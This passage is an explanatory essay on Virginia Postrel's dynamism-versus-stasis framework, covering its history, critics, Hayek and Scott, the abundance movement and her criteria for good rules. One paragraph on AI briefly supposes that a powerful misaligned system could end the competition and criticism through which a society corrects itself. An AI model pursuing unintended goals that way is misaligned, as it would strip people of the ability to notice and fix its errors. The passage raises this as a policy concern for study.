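# Dynamism versus stasis as a framework for judging technology governance

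## What do "dynamism" and "stasis" mean, and where does the distinction come from?

Dynamism and stasis are opposing political outlooks that the American journalist Virginia Postrel distinguished in the 1990s. She thought that people divided this way over technology, trade and growth, and that the older labels of left and right missed the division. Dynamists welcome a future that nobody has designed and that grows out of many separate experiments and the criticism they attract. Stasists want society either to hold still or to change according to a plan. In *The Future and Its Enemies*, Postrel (1998) described a dynamist society as one where enterprise works under predictable rules and produces progress in unpredictable ways. Its opposite is a controlled, uniform society that changes only when a central authority gives permission. Rules are therefore part of the definition of dynamism, and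 the book gives five criteria for the kind Postrel wants.

### From two camps to three

Postrel was born in 1960 and grew up in Greenville, South Carolina, then a textile town, to which she traces part of her outlook. She told Brink Lindsey (2024), in *Rethinking our vision for the future, with Virginia Postrel*, that she never believed the 1950s were wonderful even for white working-class men, because where she came from they worked in mills for bad wages. She studied English literature and a good deal of economics at Princeton, and reported for the *Wall Street Journal* and *Inc.* In 1986 she joined *Reason*, a libertarian monthly, which she edited from 1989.

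For the twentieth anniversary of Earth Day, in April 1990, Virginia Postrel read the theorists of the green movement, including E. F. Schumacher, whose bestseller *Small Is Beautiful* held up peasant societies as a model. Her resulting essay in Reason, *The Green Road to Serfdom*, identified stasis as the greens' core value, meaning an earth that hardly changes and a human society to match. In a 2022 interview with The Dispatch, *Does the Future Face New Enemies?*, she recalled being appalled. At the time she still believed what a school ecology class had taught her, that nature settles into a stable equilibrium, though she later concluded that this was wrong. But she thought it was a poor model for human beings, particularly for Southerners who remembered poverty.

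In her other essay that month, *The Ideology Shuffle*, Postrel (1990) expanded her complaint about greens into a general account of political divisions. She argued that a split between supporters of "economic dynamism" and advocates of stasis was displacing left and right, and predicted that it would define the coming decade's fights over trade, immigration, urban growth and the environment. Much of her evidence consisted of unlikely friendships. Jesse Jackson, a hero of the Democratic left, had praised the financier Michael Milken. The staff of *Chronicles*, a magazine of the traditionalist right, had held a picnic for Jeremy Rifkin, an anti-technology activist whom most people placed on the left. These friendships suggest that the old labels were inadequate, but they do not establish that a single new division runs through all four disputes.

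In 1990 the framework had only two camps, divided mostly over growth. A planner who wanted more houses, energy and science, all on a government timetable, did not clearly fit into either. Postrel got a book contract in 1995 and spent about two and a half years writing the book. While writing it, she divided stasis into two types and called this kind of planner a technocrat.

The change between Postrel's 1990 and 1998 schemes affects how the framework classifies people who like progress and want to supervise it, including many who work on AI policy. In 2025 she told Geoff Kabaservice, in *The libertarian prophet of the abundance movement, with Virginia Postrel*, that the 1990 scheme would have put the abundance movement, whose supporters want more housing and energy, on the dynamist side. Under the 1998 scheme, she puts Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson, who wrote the movement's best-known book,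 closer to the technocrats, and Klein told her that he is one. She left open which version a reader might prefer.

### Reactionaries and technocrats

Postrel starts *The Future and Its Enemies* with a television debate in which the two sides agreed throughout. The format of CNN's *Crossfire* set a guest from the left against a guest from the right. Its first edition of 1995 had Rifkin on the left and Pat Buchanan, the conservative columnist and presidential candidate, as host on the right. Rifkin described the new high-tech economy as a cruel destroyer of jobs, and Buchanan replied that Rifkin sounded like a Pat Buchanan column. Both wanted government to bring back an older world of work.

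Buchanan and Rifkin are both reactionaries in Postrel's sense, meaning that they value stability above all and want to halt change or restore a real or imagined past. Buchanan longed for the world in which his father had lived in one place and worked at one job all his life. Rifkin's ideal was a town that made its own goods, on the principle that a community probably did not need what it could not produce locally.

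Technocrats value control, and they like the future as long as someone is in charge of making it turn out as planned. Postrel's symbol for them is the "bridge to the twenty-first century" that Bill Clinton and Al Gore promised in their 1996 campaign. A bridge connects two known points, experts design it in advance, and nobody can move it once it is built. Postrel also counts Ross Perot, the businessman who ran for president in 1992 and 1996, as a technocrat. This kind of stasis is compatible with an expanding economy, since the technocrat's aim, according to Knowledge Problem's *Progress and Its Enemies* (2024), is growth by a known and predictable process.

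Postrel's clearest example is a 1974 news report on the Nixon administration's plans for an oil shortage. Federal officials proposed to ration petrol according to the quality of local public transport. Some drivers would get up to 41 gallons a month, while residents of cities with fair transit would get 37 and those in cities with good transit 33. The same office expected to tell refineries when to switch from heating oil to petrol, and one official worried aloud about what would happen if a cold wave arrived after the switch. Postrel comments that a quarter of a century later this routine story read like science fiction.

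Postrel puts Rifkin and Gore in one camp because both want to settle the shape of the future beforehand, Rifkin by preventing change and Gore by planning it. Critics have disputed ever since whether that is enough to make them allies. She concedes that the line between the two approaches is blurry, since a plan can serve reactionary values. Perot is an example. In 2025 she listed him with Buchanan among the nationalists who opposed free trade.

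Individual politicians are even harder to classify. In 1984 Newt Gingrich, later the Republican Speaker of the House in the second half of the 1990s, admired the personal-computer boom but worried that it formed no coherent picture, and he spoke well of Minitel, the terminal network run by the French state telephone company. Yet at the 1996 Republican convention he brought an Olympic beach volleyball player on stage and praised the sport as something that no bureaucrat would have planned. Pundits of both parties winced, but Postrel thought he was right. Her terms seem more reliable for classifying proposals than people, so it is safer to apply them to proposals.

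### Why many experiments and not one plan

Postrel distrusts plans, even well-meant ones, because of a claim about knowledge. She took much of it from the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek and some from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. An example from her book illustrates the reasoning. In C-SPAN's *The Future and Its Enemies* (1999), an interview about the book, she discussed a finding from the *Wall Street Journal* that Cambodian families owned about 80 percent of California's doughnut shops. She uses the example mainly to show how chance can shape an industry, but it also contains each step of her larger argument about knowledge.

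A Cambodian refugee came to Southern California after the war and took a job in a doughnut shop. He noticed that the trade suited him because it required hard work but little English or capital. He started his own business and hired other Cambodians, and the trade spread through the community.

Suppose a state office had planned California's doughnut shops instead. It would have needed to know which corners had hungry commuters at six in the morning, what rent each landlord would accept, and whose cousin was willing to work nights. Each person knows only the few such facts that affect their own life, and the facts change from week to week. This is what Hayek meant by dispersed knowledge. A diligent office could gather some of it, but never all, and much of it would be out of date by the time the plan was ready.

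A bigger survey would not solve this, because part of what a baker knows is tacit, Polanyi's word for knowledge that people use but cannot put into words. A baker can feel when the dough is ready and can teach an apprentice at the same table, but could not write that knowledge on a form. Postrel gives herself as another example, since after nearly ten years as editor she could only partly explain what made a good *Reason* article.

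Planners also lack knowledge that doesn't exist until someone tries something. Doughnuts are not a Cambodian food, and before the first refugee tried the business, no one knew that Cambodians would come to dominate it. A plan can draw only on what its authors know when they write it, so it leaves out whatever the next attempt would have taught them.

Attempts also fail, and larger ones do more damage when they do. If one family misjudges what customers on a street want, only its shop closes, and the neighbours can learn from the mistake. Customers show what they think of a shop by buying or staying away, and their choices affect prices, through which people who have never met can learn from them. If the state office misjudges, every shop makes the same mistake at once, and there is no differently run shop nearby whose results would reveal it.

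Over the years, all this gave California hundreds of doughnut shops, a network of specialised suppliers and a larger market for doughnuts. Nobody designed this arrangement. Hayek called a pattern that arises from many people's separate choices "spontaneous order". Postrel, who often calls it "emergent order", sees it in science as well as in markets. She compares the two views of knowledge to trees. Stasists imagine a Los Angeles palm, with a long trunk of common knowledge and a tuft of special knowledge at the top, so that anyone who knows the trunk can direct the rest. Dynamists imagine an elm, which also has a common trunk but puts most of its growth into the branches.

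Legislators faced a problem of tacit knowledge when they considered the V-chip, a device that lets parents block television programmes by their rating. In the debates, Postrel told C-SPAN, everyone cited *Schindler's List* as a violent film that no sensible rule should keep from children. It became the first programme shown on network television with the rating that would have blocked it, and one congressman objected that it should not have aired at all. People could tell the film from *Terminator 2*, but they could not write the difference into a rating scale. Meanwhile, internet filters, which had developed without a mandate, offered parents many different settings. The story is strong evidence against a single official scale, but weaker evidence against the chip itself, because each household could decide whether to use it.

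This reasoning doesn't imply that change is good in itself. Postrel complained in 1999 that some readers thought she favoured every change, when her position was that people should be free to try things and others should be free to say the results are bad or to do better. The reasoning also depends on failures staying small and on other people still being around to benefit from them, as is the case in the doughnut trade.

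### A liberalism that puts learning first

Postrel coined the word "dynamist" because she wanted something broader than "libertarian". She told C-SPAN that most libertarians are dynamists but not all dynamists are libertarians. Daniel Casse, who reviewed her book in *Commentary* in 1999, saw the scheme as an attempt to repackage libertarianism. His suspicion is understandable, since she edited a libertarian magazine and most of the people the book criticizes favor some kind of regulation.

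She has since accepted some of the blame. She told The Dispatch in 2022 that her chief regret about the book was not spelling out the difference at greater length: "It is in there, but people don't see it." She pointed to redistribution and intellectual property as issues on which the book prescribes no position for dynamists. She had also grown more concerned about the people change displaces and the communities it breaks up, and by then she preferred to call herself a classical liberal.

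Postrel gave her most useful definition in 2025, when she told Kabaservice that dynamism is a form of liberalism "that centers learning as opposed to centering justice or centering freedom". She values the other two, but asks about learning first. A strict libertarian judges a policy by whether the state is coercing somebody, while Postrel asks whether people can still try things, find out what went wrong and correct it. Some state action passes her test, and no regulation fails merely because it is a regulation. In the same conversation, she floated a carbon tax as a way for government to create a price, which can then pass information between people as other prices do, and said that she does not regard the state as the enemy.

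Postrel uses "dynamism" to mean an outlook on how societies should change, but others use the word differently. The Nobel-winning economist Edmund Phelps uses it to mean a quality of economies, and he stresses the personal satisfaction that people find in an innovative one. The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz uses the phrase "American dynamism" to refer mostly to new technology for national security and law enforcement.

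### The puzzle that AI poses

In arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), "frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the term covers different systems from year to year. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Once copies have spread, the developer cannot recall them. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend.

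AI seems to be a dynamist's technology. Millions of people can try it on problems that no ministry would have thought of, and with open-weight models they can also modify the system itself and share what they find. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has applied Postrel's vocabulary to the debate over AI safety, where it fits less well because some of the failures people fear from frontier AI could be permanent. When a doughnut shop fails, another can replace it. But a powerful misaligned system, or a small group with sole control of an obedient one, might end the competition and criticism through which a society notices its mistakes. A person who wants the future to stay open therefore has a reason to allow experiments with AI and a reason to stop some of them, and the definitions alone do not settle which should take priority.

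## Do planners and reactionaries really share one outlook?

Postrel argues that planners and reactionaries belong in a single stasist camp because both disapprove of "emergent, complex messiness" and disagree only about which future to impose. Mere Orthodoxy, a Christian magazine, picked out that phrase from her book in its review. If she is right, a dynamist can treat the two groups as one opponent.

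The alliances are the easiest part of her case to check. James Ceaser, a University of Virginia political scientist, listed some in the Washington Examiner's *Forward to the Future*, a review that first ran in *The Weekly Standard* in January 1999. Buchanan's followers had joined those of Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, on trade. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had sided with the editors of the conservative *National Review* on immigration. Buchanan and Rifkin had already allied over technology.

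People with nothing else in common often vote the same way, so alliances alone are weak evidence of a shared outlook. In *After Socialism*, a speech to the Mont Pelerin Society, a group of classical liberals, Postrel (1999) argued that stasists also "share a worldview and similar rhetoric". She said critics on the left had largely shifted from calling markets unfair to calling them unsettling. The sociologist Richard Sennett, for example, attacked modern capitalism more for its instability than for its wages. The bioethicist Daniel Callahan wanted a "steady state medicine" with finite goals. In the political centre, the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. warned that computers were turning the market into a juggernaut that undercut national management of interest rates and exchange rates.

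Schlesinger and Sennett blame the same thing for different losses. Sennett misses a settled working life, while Schlesinger misses a government's ability to steer.

The overlap is closer in the arguments stasists use against particular changes. One is to count only the possible downsides of a new thing. Postrel's example is a conservative who objected when London let its buses come in different colours, arguing that the gain was merely potential while the loss of uniformly red buses was certain. Another is to treat every annoyance as a harm to third parties, so that a neighbour's garage front counts as a kind of pollution. Planners and reactionaries can both use these arguments, which leave little room for trying things.

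Planners and reactionaries also write similar rules. In Reason's *The Bonds of Life*, Postrel lists regulations that fix categories in place, such as rules that offices do not belong in homes, that a full-time job means five eight-hour days rather than four ten-hour ones, and that nobody may use AM radio frequencies for mobile phones. Someone who didn't know who wrote such a rule could not tell whether its purpose was orderly progress or preservation. Postrel found that reactionaries demand the same detailed compliance with bureaucratic standards as technocrats do.

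Her strongest argument for grouping reactionaries with planners is that stopping change takes force. She told C-SPAN that anyone who wondered what a return to peasant life would take should look at Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge emptied the cities. People leave villages, change jobs and buy foreign goods unless somebody stops them. So a reactionary who wants to keep a whole country from changing needs a planner's powers, and probably more of them than the planner does. The argument doesn't apply to a reactionary who wants only his own community to stay the same.

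### Jim Crow and Peru

Postrel offers two historical cases in which, on her reading, one set of laws combined reactionary goals with technocratic methods.

Postrel sees both a technocrat's urge to regulate business and a reactionary's urge to preserve the social order in the laws that segregated railways in the American South. In her account, which draws on the historian Edward Ayers, black passengers in the late nineteenth century bought tickets for unsegregated first-class cars and successfully sued railways that refused to honor them. The companies did not want to police race relations, face lawsuits for doing so, or run extra cars. Ayers adds that some white Southerners blamed the railways for putting profits ahead of the region's welfare. Southern legislatures then required segregated accommodation, and the Supreme Court upheld Louisiana's law in *Plessy v. Ferguson*.

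The story is indisputably an example of reaction, but it is a weaker example of technocracy because it contains no experts and no plan for progress, only angry legislators who already resented the railways' economic power. It is good evidence that reactionaries will use planners' tools, but it offers little evidence either way on whether planners share the reactionaries' outlook.

Peru fits better because its officials did run an elaborate administrative system. In his 1989 book *The Other Path*, the economist Hernando de Soto reports his team's finding that legally opening a small garment factory there took 289 days, 11 permits and $1,231, or thirty-two times the monthly minimum living wage. Opening a small shop took 43 days and nearly $600. Neither sum included equipment or stock. Many former peasants who had moved to the cities could not afford these costs and worked outside the law. Their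 informal sector built almost half the housing in Lima, ran almost all urban mass transport, and provided about half of Peru's employment and nearly 40 percent of its economic output.

Postrel describes this as a traditional hierarchy that maintained itself through complex regulations and the experts who administered them. De Soto's figures show that the rules shut poor people out, but not that anyone wrote them to preserve a social order. De Soto called the system mercantilist, meaning that the state gave privileges to favoured groups, and people can protect a privilege without holding a view about the future. In her 1999 speech, Postrel set aside farm subsidies and "corporate welfare" because she saw them as the work of competing interest groups with no ideology behind it. It is hard to see why Lima's permits should count as evidence of an outlook if American farm subsidies do not.

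### What the first reviewers objected to

The book got many favorable reviews, but several reviewers objected to the division between dynamism and stasis. Kirkus Reviews (1998) asked whether a complex world could be sorted so neatly, and complained that Postrel seemed to regard all current social criticism as stasist.

Daniel Casse, in *Commentary*, thought the left-right coalitions were temporary and tactical. He was not a neutral judge, since Reason's *Laissez Fear* had mocked him for arguing that big government was no great problem, a view that put him fairly close to the technocrats by Postrel's standards. His claim that the coalitions were temporary has held up poorly. More than two decades later, RealClearPolicy's *Dynamism as a Public Philosophy* (2022) found nationalist conservatives and mainstream progressives together behind industrial policy, worker protections and trust-busting.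 But the article described their bond as "a policy affinity, if not an ideological one", which fits better with his claim that the coalitions were tactical.

Ceaser doubted that the new division would organise politics. He thought it far more likely that in ten years Americans would still be arguing about traditional questions of justice, and that their problems would come from some hostile force abroad. The attacks of 11 September 2001 followed less than three years later. Postrel told Kabaservice that everybody then started paying attention to foreign policy and her ideas went dormant, though she thinks they are now reviving. Ceaser also listed Ross Perot as a reactionary, while the book classes him as a technocrat, which suggests that even an attentive reader could not always tell the two kinds of stasist apart.

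Ceaser's more serious objection was that Postrel praises orders that nobody planned, yet her account repeatedly relies on "architects" to build the frameworks in which such orders can grow. Paulina Borsook, a critic of Silicon Valley libertarianism, made a related argument in a passage that Mars Hill Audio's *the problem with dynamism without direction* reprints. She wrote that dynamism depends on stable public structures that Postrel's spectrum leaves out, such as sanitation, schools and waterways, and on legal changes that let women vote and own property. Postrel can fairly reply that she always wanted good rules, but if a government deliberately designs some of those rules, a taste for central design cannot be what distinguishes stasists.

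The sociologist Alan Wolfe discussed the book in *The New Republic* as part of a larger attack on American conservatism, which National Review's *Big, Bad Wolfe* (1999) called blistering and in places very unfair. Wolfe found the book lively but dismissed its examples from nature and technology as "all metaphors" that did not add up to a political agenda. Grouping planners with reactionaries is open to the same complaint. The claim that Buchanan and Gore both want to freeze the future is partly a figure of speech, and a tariff affects people very differently from a government plan for an information superhighway.

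In *The Public Interest*, Hillel Fradkin complained that Postrel "vastly overestimates the defects of the Right". He argued that conservatives would defend the limited government that her open society requires. If so, some people with reactionary tastes are her allies on the rules that matter most to her.

The sharpest criticism came from the libertarian philosopher David Gordon in *Ask a Silly Question* (The Mises Review, 1999). Gordon accepted much of Postrel's Hayekian case against planners but denied that it followed from anything about change. Supporters of central planning of science, he argued, need not oppose radical innovations, because they only want a central body to decide which ones to pursue. Such a body may well stifle innovation in practice, but Postrel has to show that it would and can't infer it from the word "control". Reactionaries obviously want the changes that would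 lead to the society they prefer, and they need not force anyone. When the journalist Charlotte Allen wrote "don't let Wal-Mart wreck your downtown", Postrel read it as a call for political action. Gordon saw no evidence for that, since Allen might simply have been asking people to shop elsewhere.

### Two questions on one axis

Gordon's objections work because Postrel's single axis combines the question of whether a person wants society to change with the question of whether a central authority should direct the outcome or leave it to people's own choices. Answering one doesn't settle the other, so four positions are possible, and people hold all of them.

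| | Through central direction | Through people's own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Wants change | Ezra Klein, who calls himself a technocrat | Virginia Postrel |
| Wants to keep things as they are | Pat Buchanan, who would raise trade barriers | The Amish, who keep old ways in their own communities |

These are matters of degree, and Klein doesn't want officials to direct everything. But some people do hold the bottom right-hand position, and Postrel herself gave an example. After George Bush lost the 1992 election, a reader asked her how clinging mindlessly to the status quo differed from choosing it because it looked like the best option. In Reason's *Letters*, she replied that the question raised the most subtle difficulties with her model. She said that clinging to the status quo may make perfect sense for an individual, but that this doesn't justify imposing it on everybody else, as Buchanan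 would by raising barriers to trade. A free society, she wrote, lets people who dislike change carve out private spheres, as the Amish do.

It is a good answer, but it weakens the framework. If a dynamist society welcomes the Amish and objects to Buchanan's tariffs, then only the question about direction decides who counts as a dynamist, and the question about change is irrelevant. On this reading, planners and reactionaries do share a willingness to impose a pattern on other people, but "stasis" is a misleading name for it because a planner may impose very rapid change.

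In the same reply, Postrel also listed segregated schools and all-Christian workplaces, which were then illegal, among the institutions that a free society should permit, much as she might dislike them. This suggests that she objects mainly to the compulsion in the Jim Crow railway laws. A black traveller would have been no better off if a railway had refused to serve him by its own choice, but her test would have helped him less.

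The two questions are also harder to separate in practice than the table suggests. An Amish family can keep its horse and buggy whatever the neighbours drive, but a quiet town centre or a street of small shops depends on what everybody else does. Postrel admitted that individual choices would change society over time and leave some people unhappy. In a passage that The Mises Review quotes, she argues that if every voluntary experiment had to leave other people's lives alone, there could be no experiments. Gordon called this a tautology, which is a little harsh, since it describes a real drawback of preservation, though a town can't use it to decide how much of that drawback to accept. People who want to preserve something shared therefore have a reason to call in an authority, and this may explain better than a common philosophy does why so many reactionaries adopt planners' methods.

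### How Hayek and Scott drew the lines

Hayek, Postrel's main authority, put planners and reactionaries in separate camps. In "Why I Am Not a Conservative", the postscript to *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he placed conservatives, socialists and liberals at the three corners of a triangle. By liberals he meant people who want limited government and free markets.

Some of the essay supports Postrel. Hayek accuses conservatives of fearing change and being fond of authority, and he thinks that, like socialists, they worry less about how to limit the power of government than about who holds it. He also expects conservatives to lose, because they offer no direction of their own and so can slow a movement others have started but not redirect it. Yet he credits conservative thinkers with a real understanding of institutions that nobody designed, such as language, law and morals. Planners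 lack that understanding, so reactionaries are closer to Hayek on this subject.

The political scientist James C. Scott went further in *Seeing Like a State*, published in 1998, the same year as Postrel's book. Scott described "high modernism", an extreme confidence that experts can redesign society on scientific lines. He thought it did the most damage when an authoritarian state imposed it on people too weak to resist. His cases include Soviet collective farms, the planned city of Brasília, and the Tanzanian campaign of the 1970s that moved millions of people into new villages, often by force.

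Like Postrel, Scott believed that planners destroy practical knowledge that they cannot see and that its owners cannot fully write down. But in his cases, the people with that knowledge were often peasants who resisted in order to keep farming as they had before. Sorting people by whether they like stability would put a Tanzanian villager in the same camp as the official who came to move him. Postrel's reply about the Amish would take the villager out of that camp, but only by dropping the liking for stability from the test.

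Scott counts the architect Le Corbusier among the leading high modernists, and Postrel has also used him as a warning to her own side. In an article that Cato Unbound's *Post-Apocalyptic Libertarianism* (2007) quotes, she likened the libertarianism of Ayn Rand and Murray Rothbard, with its search for certainty, to Le Corbusier's plans to remake Paris. She contrasted it with the tradition of Hume, Smith, Hayek and Milton Friedman, who looked for facts and for solutions to specific problems. So the wish for one correct design can appear even among people who want almost no state.

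The urban writer Jane Jacobs is hard to fit into almost any classification. Postrel counts her as a dynamist for her account of how city streets work without a plan, and Scott uses her arguments against Le Corbusier. But Jacobs also fought to save existing New York neighbourhoods from redevelopment. *Enlightened Reactionaries* (NeCastro, 2020), a political science dissertation, groups her with Christopher Lasch, a social critic whom Postrel puts among the reactionaries.

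### Where the abundance movement fits

In 1990 Postrel was mostly asking whether people wanted growth, and by 1998 she was also asking who should direct it. That is why the abundance movement counts as dynamist under her 1990 scheme but as closer to technocratic under her 1998 one.

Klein and Postrel both favor growth but disagree about its direction. In her review of *Abundance*, Klein's book with Thompson, Postrel called the authors allies for now because they share her beliefs that more is better than less and that a good society is not zero-sum. *Abundance* laments that California has spent years and a great deal of money on high-speed rail and has little to show for it except studies, while China has built a large network. Postrel told Kabaservice that Klein and Thompson never ask whether California should build the line. Even on housing, she thinks, they pay too little attention to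 what a government can learn from prices about which homes people want and where.

The movement's opponents include people Postrel would call reactionaries. She counts the environmental writer Bill McKibben among them because she believes his real aim is for rich countries to consume less, whatever happens to the climate. In this dispute, dynamists are helping technocrats fight reactionaries over housing and energy. If technocrats and reactionaries formed a single stasist camp, we would expect them to be allied against the dynamists instead.

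Many obstacles to building come from lawsuits and permit hearings rather than from planners' or reactionaries' visions of the future. In the 1970s, public-interest law firms began to sue under statutes such as the California Environmental Quality Act. That law applied specifically to government, but litigation extended it to private builders who only needed a permit. Activists and people with time to attend hearings gained the power to block projects, a power most residents never use. Postrel calls the result "vetocracy" and accepts that it isn't the classic rule of experts, but she thinks the effects are very similar. A city can stop changing this way even if none of the people who sue wants a static city.

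Technocrats have also sided with dynamists before. In the late 1990s many on the centre-left joined dynamists in leaving the internet alone, and Postrel credits that alliance with the internet's freewheeling early years. In her 1999 speech she welcomed Larry Summers, then the US treasury secretary, as a new ally of markets. Summers had said the main lesson of economics was the power of the invisible hand, and had called this Hayek's legacy. Postrel counted him as a dynamist of the centre, and thought the American centre was full of "chastened technocrats" who had learned the practical limits of state action. In 2025 she told Kabaservice that technocrats are at least a plurality, and that whether a society gets dynamism depends a good deal on whom they choose as allies.

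This is a more accurate picture of politics than two fixed camps, and it comes from Postrel herself. Grouping planners with reactionaries does explain why a tariff and an industrial plan can attract some of the same supporters, since both need an authority that can overrule people's separate choices. But it hides the people who want only to keep their own way of life, and it makes technocrats look harder to persuade than they are. A technocrat wants a result and may give up a mandate if shown that a price or a simpler rule would achieve it, while someone who thinks a new technology should not exist won't care how well the rules for it work.

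## What makes a rule dynamist?

A technocrat who gives up a mandate usually needs some other rule to put in its place. Postrel describes what that rule should look like in the fifth chapter of her book, which Reason printed as "The Bonds of Life". The chapter opens with rules that her seven-year-old niece, Rachel, listed on hearing what her aunt was writing about, such as looking both ways before crossing the street and never eating old mayonnaise. Postrel approves of Rachel's rules, which condense a lot of experience and leave people free to make exceptions when they know better. She objects when legislators turn such detailed advice into law, because the law then penalizes people for breaking a rule even if they harmed nobody.

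Postrel thinks the rules that bind everybody should be general, predictable and slow to change. She intends her five criteria for such rules to apply to computer networks and scientific communities as well as governments.

### The five criteria

Dynamist rules let people, alone or in groups, "act on their own knowledge". This follows from Hayek's point that knowledge is dispersed, since anyone who prescribes the details of a job has to know them. When the British hairdresser Vidal Sassoon moved to New York in 1966, the state required him to pass a cosmetology test before he could practise. It included finger waves and reverse pincurls, which he said nobody had used since silent films. He refused to take the test and eventually got the regulators to promise to change it.

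The lawyer Philip Howard had proposed a milder remedy for such cases, letting officials use common sense when they apply detailed regulations. Postrel answers that New York's officials thought they were already using common sense, as when the head of the cosmetology department complained that in Britain you couldn't tell the boys from the girls.

Sassoon's story is good evidence that a licensing test can freeze a trade's old methods. It doesn't show that a state should have no test, since one that covered only the safe use of chemicals would have left him free to cut hair as he liked. Even that test would need to exempt people who don't use chemicals. JoAnne Cornwell, a San Diego professor and hairstylist, sued California for imposing its chemical-oriented requirements on people who only braid and lock hair.

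Rule-makers can lack knowledge even when they have total power. In 1985 the programmer Chip Morningstar and his colleagues built Habitat, an online world for the Commodore 64 home computer, and wrote every rule in it. Some players noticed that one machine sold dolls for 75 tokens while a pawn machine in another region paid 100. They bought and resold dolls for hours, then did the same with crystal balls, which cost 18,000 tokens and sold for 30,000. Habitat's money supply quintupled overnight. The designers also spent weeks on a treasure hunt that one player solved in less than a day, and they soon saw the value of letting users invent their own games.

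Another criterion is that rules should "apply to simple, generic units" which people can combine in many ways. Someone who writes detailed categories into a rule has to guess which categories will matter later. The designers of a shipping container don't have to guess what it will hold, because it carries chainsaws or Barbie dolls equally well and moves from train to lorry to ship without anyone unpacking it. The internet's basic protocols treat packets of data the same way, so people could later use the network for things its designers had not imagined. In law, the generic unit is a person. Ordinary contract law concerns two parties, A and B, and has no separate rules for landlords and tenants or for rich and poor. A container is also a rigid standard, and shippers are free to choose what goes inside because they have all accepted that standard.

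Postrel also wants rules to permit "credible, understandable, enduring, and enforceable commitments". She borrows a hypothetical example from Hernando de Soto, in which he owns a button-making machine and a friend has the contacts to sell the buttons. They agree to split the proceeds 60–40, but no court will enforce the deal over the long term. So the friend goes into business with a relative, who makes worse buttons. People need to rely on each other before they will risk much on an experiment, and without enforcement they can rely only on family. Postrel thinks it is wrong to presume either that people can't make their own arrangements or that those arrangements always enforce themselves.

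Rules should also "protect criticism, competition, and feedback", because people learn from trial and error only if somebody notices the errors, and the person who made a mistake is often the least willing to notice it. Postrel therefore insists that nobody should have the privilege of experimenting while sheltered from the effects of failure. In 1970 Toyota learned that Volkswagen could change the dies on a 1,000-ton press in two hours, half the time Toyota took. After six months of work Toyota was faster than Volkswagen, and it eventually cut the change to three minutes. American carmakers, who would otherwise have thought this impossible, then had to rebuild their own production. A tariff high enough to keep Toyota's cars out would have protected them from both the losses and the need to learn from Toyota.

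Her last criterion is that people can create "nested, competing frameworks of more-specific rules" within a dynamist framework. Postrel's best example is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s overfishing threatened the stocks, and fishers sometimes fought over the good spots. The local cooperative experimented for more than a decade before it found a system that lasted. Each boat gets two turns a year at every fishing location, and the locations are far enough apart that no boat blocks its neighbour's nets. The system needs almost no policing, because anyone who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the fisher whose turn it is.

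Ostrom thought central officials could not have written these rules without assigning staff to fish in the area for a long time, since outsiders can hardly map the value of each site. The fishers still relied on the state, because national law allowed cooperatives to make such arrangements and the local authorities accepted the list of assignments each year.

### Rigid rules inside a loose framework

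The Alanya scheme is as detailed as the petrol rationing that Nixon's officials planned in 1974. It sets who may fish where and when, and leaves individual fishers little choice. Postrel approves of the fishers' rota but finds the petrol plan absurd because of who wrote the rules and who could change them. The fishers made their own rules, saw the results in their catch, and could propose something better. A driver in a city with good public transport would have had no way to change the 33-gallon ration.

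Postrel therefore does not object to rigid rules as such. McDonald's may want the same menu everywhere, and a basketball coach may make his team stick to one set of plays. Each has chosen consistency over innovation, and if the choice is bad, customers can eat elsewhere and other teams will win. Their rivals also let everyone compare the rigid rule with alternatives. A legislature that imposed one menu on every restaurant would remove that comparison, as would a state plan for doughnut shops. By the same reasoning, she accepts both Bob Jones University, a fundamentalist Christian college, and freewheeling Berkeley, as long as students and teachers can choose between them.

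All this depends on how easily people can leave. A diner loses nothing by going to another restaurant, but a fisher with a boat and a family in Alanya would give up a great deal by moving to another port. Postrel points out that fishers can also stay and argue for a different scheme. That is a real safeguard, but it is closer to voting than to competition, and a fisher who always loses the vote is in much the same position as the driver.

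### Epstein's six rules

Postrel took the phrase "simple rules for a complex world" from the title of a 1995 book by Richard Epstein, then a law professor at the University of Chicago. Epstein argued that six principles could order the law of a modern society. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that co-published the book, summarizes them. Under them, people own themselves, may acquire things that nobody owns, and may make contracts. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, provides redress for violence, theft and fraud. People may override private property only in cases of overwhelming necessity, and a government that takes or regulates property must compensate the owner. Epstein wanted government to set the rules of the road and leave "the composition of the traffic" alone.

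Epstein, who said Hayek had heavily influenced him, extended Hayek's argument about planners' knowledge from state ownership to regulation. He argued that regulation transfers some of an owner's rights to the state, whose officials have their own interests and the same gaps in knowledge as planners. He saw no sharp line between regulation and state ownership. This seems hasty, because a regulator who limits a factory's smoke needs to know far less than a planner who decides what the factory makes.

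Postrel's debt to Epstein is clearest in the criteria about generic units and commitments. The parties A and B are his, and he described them as "colorless, odorless, and timeless". But his six principles are themselves rules, while her five criteria are tests that many different rules might pass. They also judge success differently. David Gordon explained in *A Libertarian's Plea* (The Mises Review, 1995) that Epstein valued simplicity only as a means to efficiency. Epstein admitted that the simplest rule for lawsuits would be that the plaintiff always wins, but he wanted rules whose better incentives justified the cost of running them. Postrel instead asks whether people can go on learning under a rule, which is harder to measure.

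Even Epstein could not keep his rules simple. His principle of necessity allows a man dying of thirst in the desert to take another's water and pay only the market price. Epstein also applied it to divorce and to conspiracies against competition. In *Keep it Simple, Solons*, a review of Epstein's *Simple Rules for a Complex World* in Reason, the lawyer Michael McMenamin wrote that any rule that can handle all that is not simple. Heidi Li Feldman, in a review with the same title as the book, found neither his definition of simplicity nor his rules particularly transparent.

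### Smoke, garages and barbecue grills

None of Postrel's five criteria mentions harm to bystanders, but she discussed it in two columns written soon after the book. In *External Cost* (*Reason*, 1999), she attacks writers who call almost anything pollution. For example, the economist Robert Frank argued that a job seeker who buys a custom-tailored interview suit harms other job seekers, just as a motorist harms others by disconnecting a catalytic converter. The political scientist David Lowenthal defended censorship by asking whether there was such a thing as moral pollution. Postrel objects that this kind of argument has no limit, because every action affects somebody.

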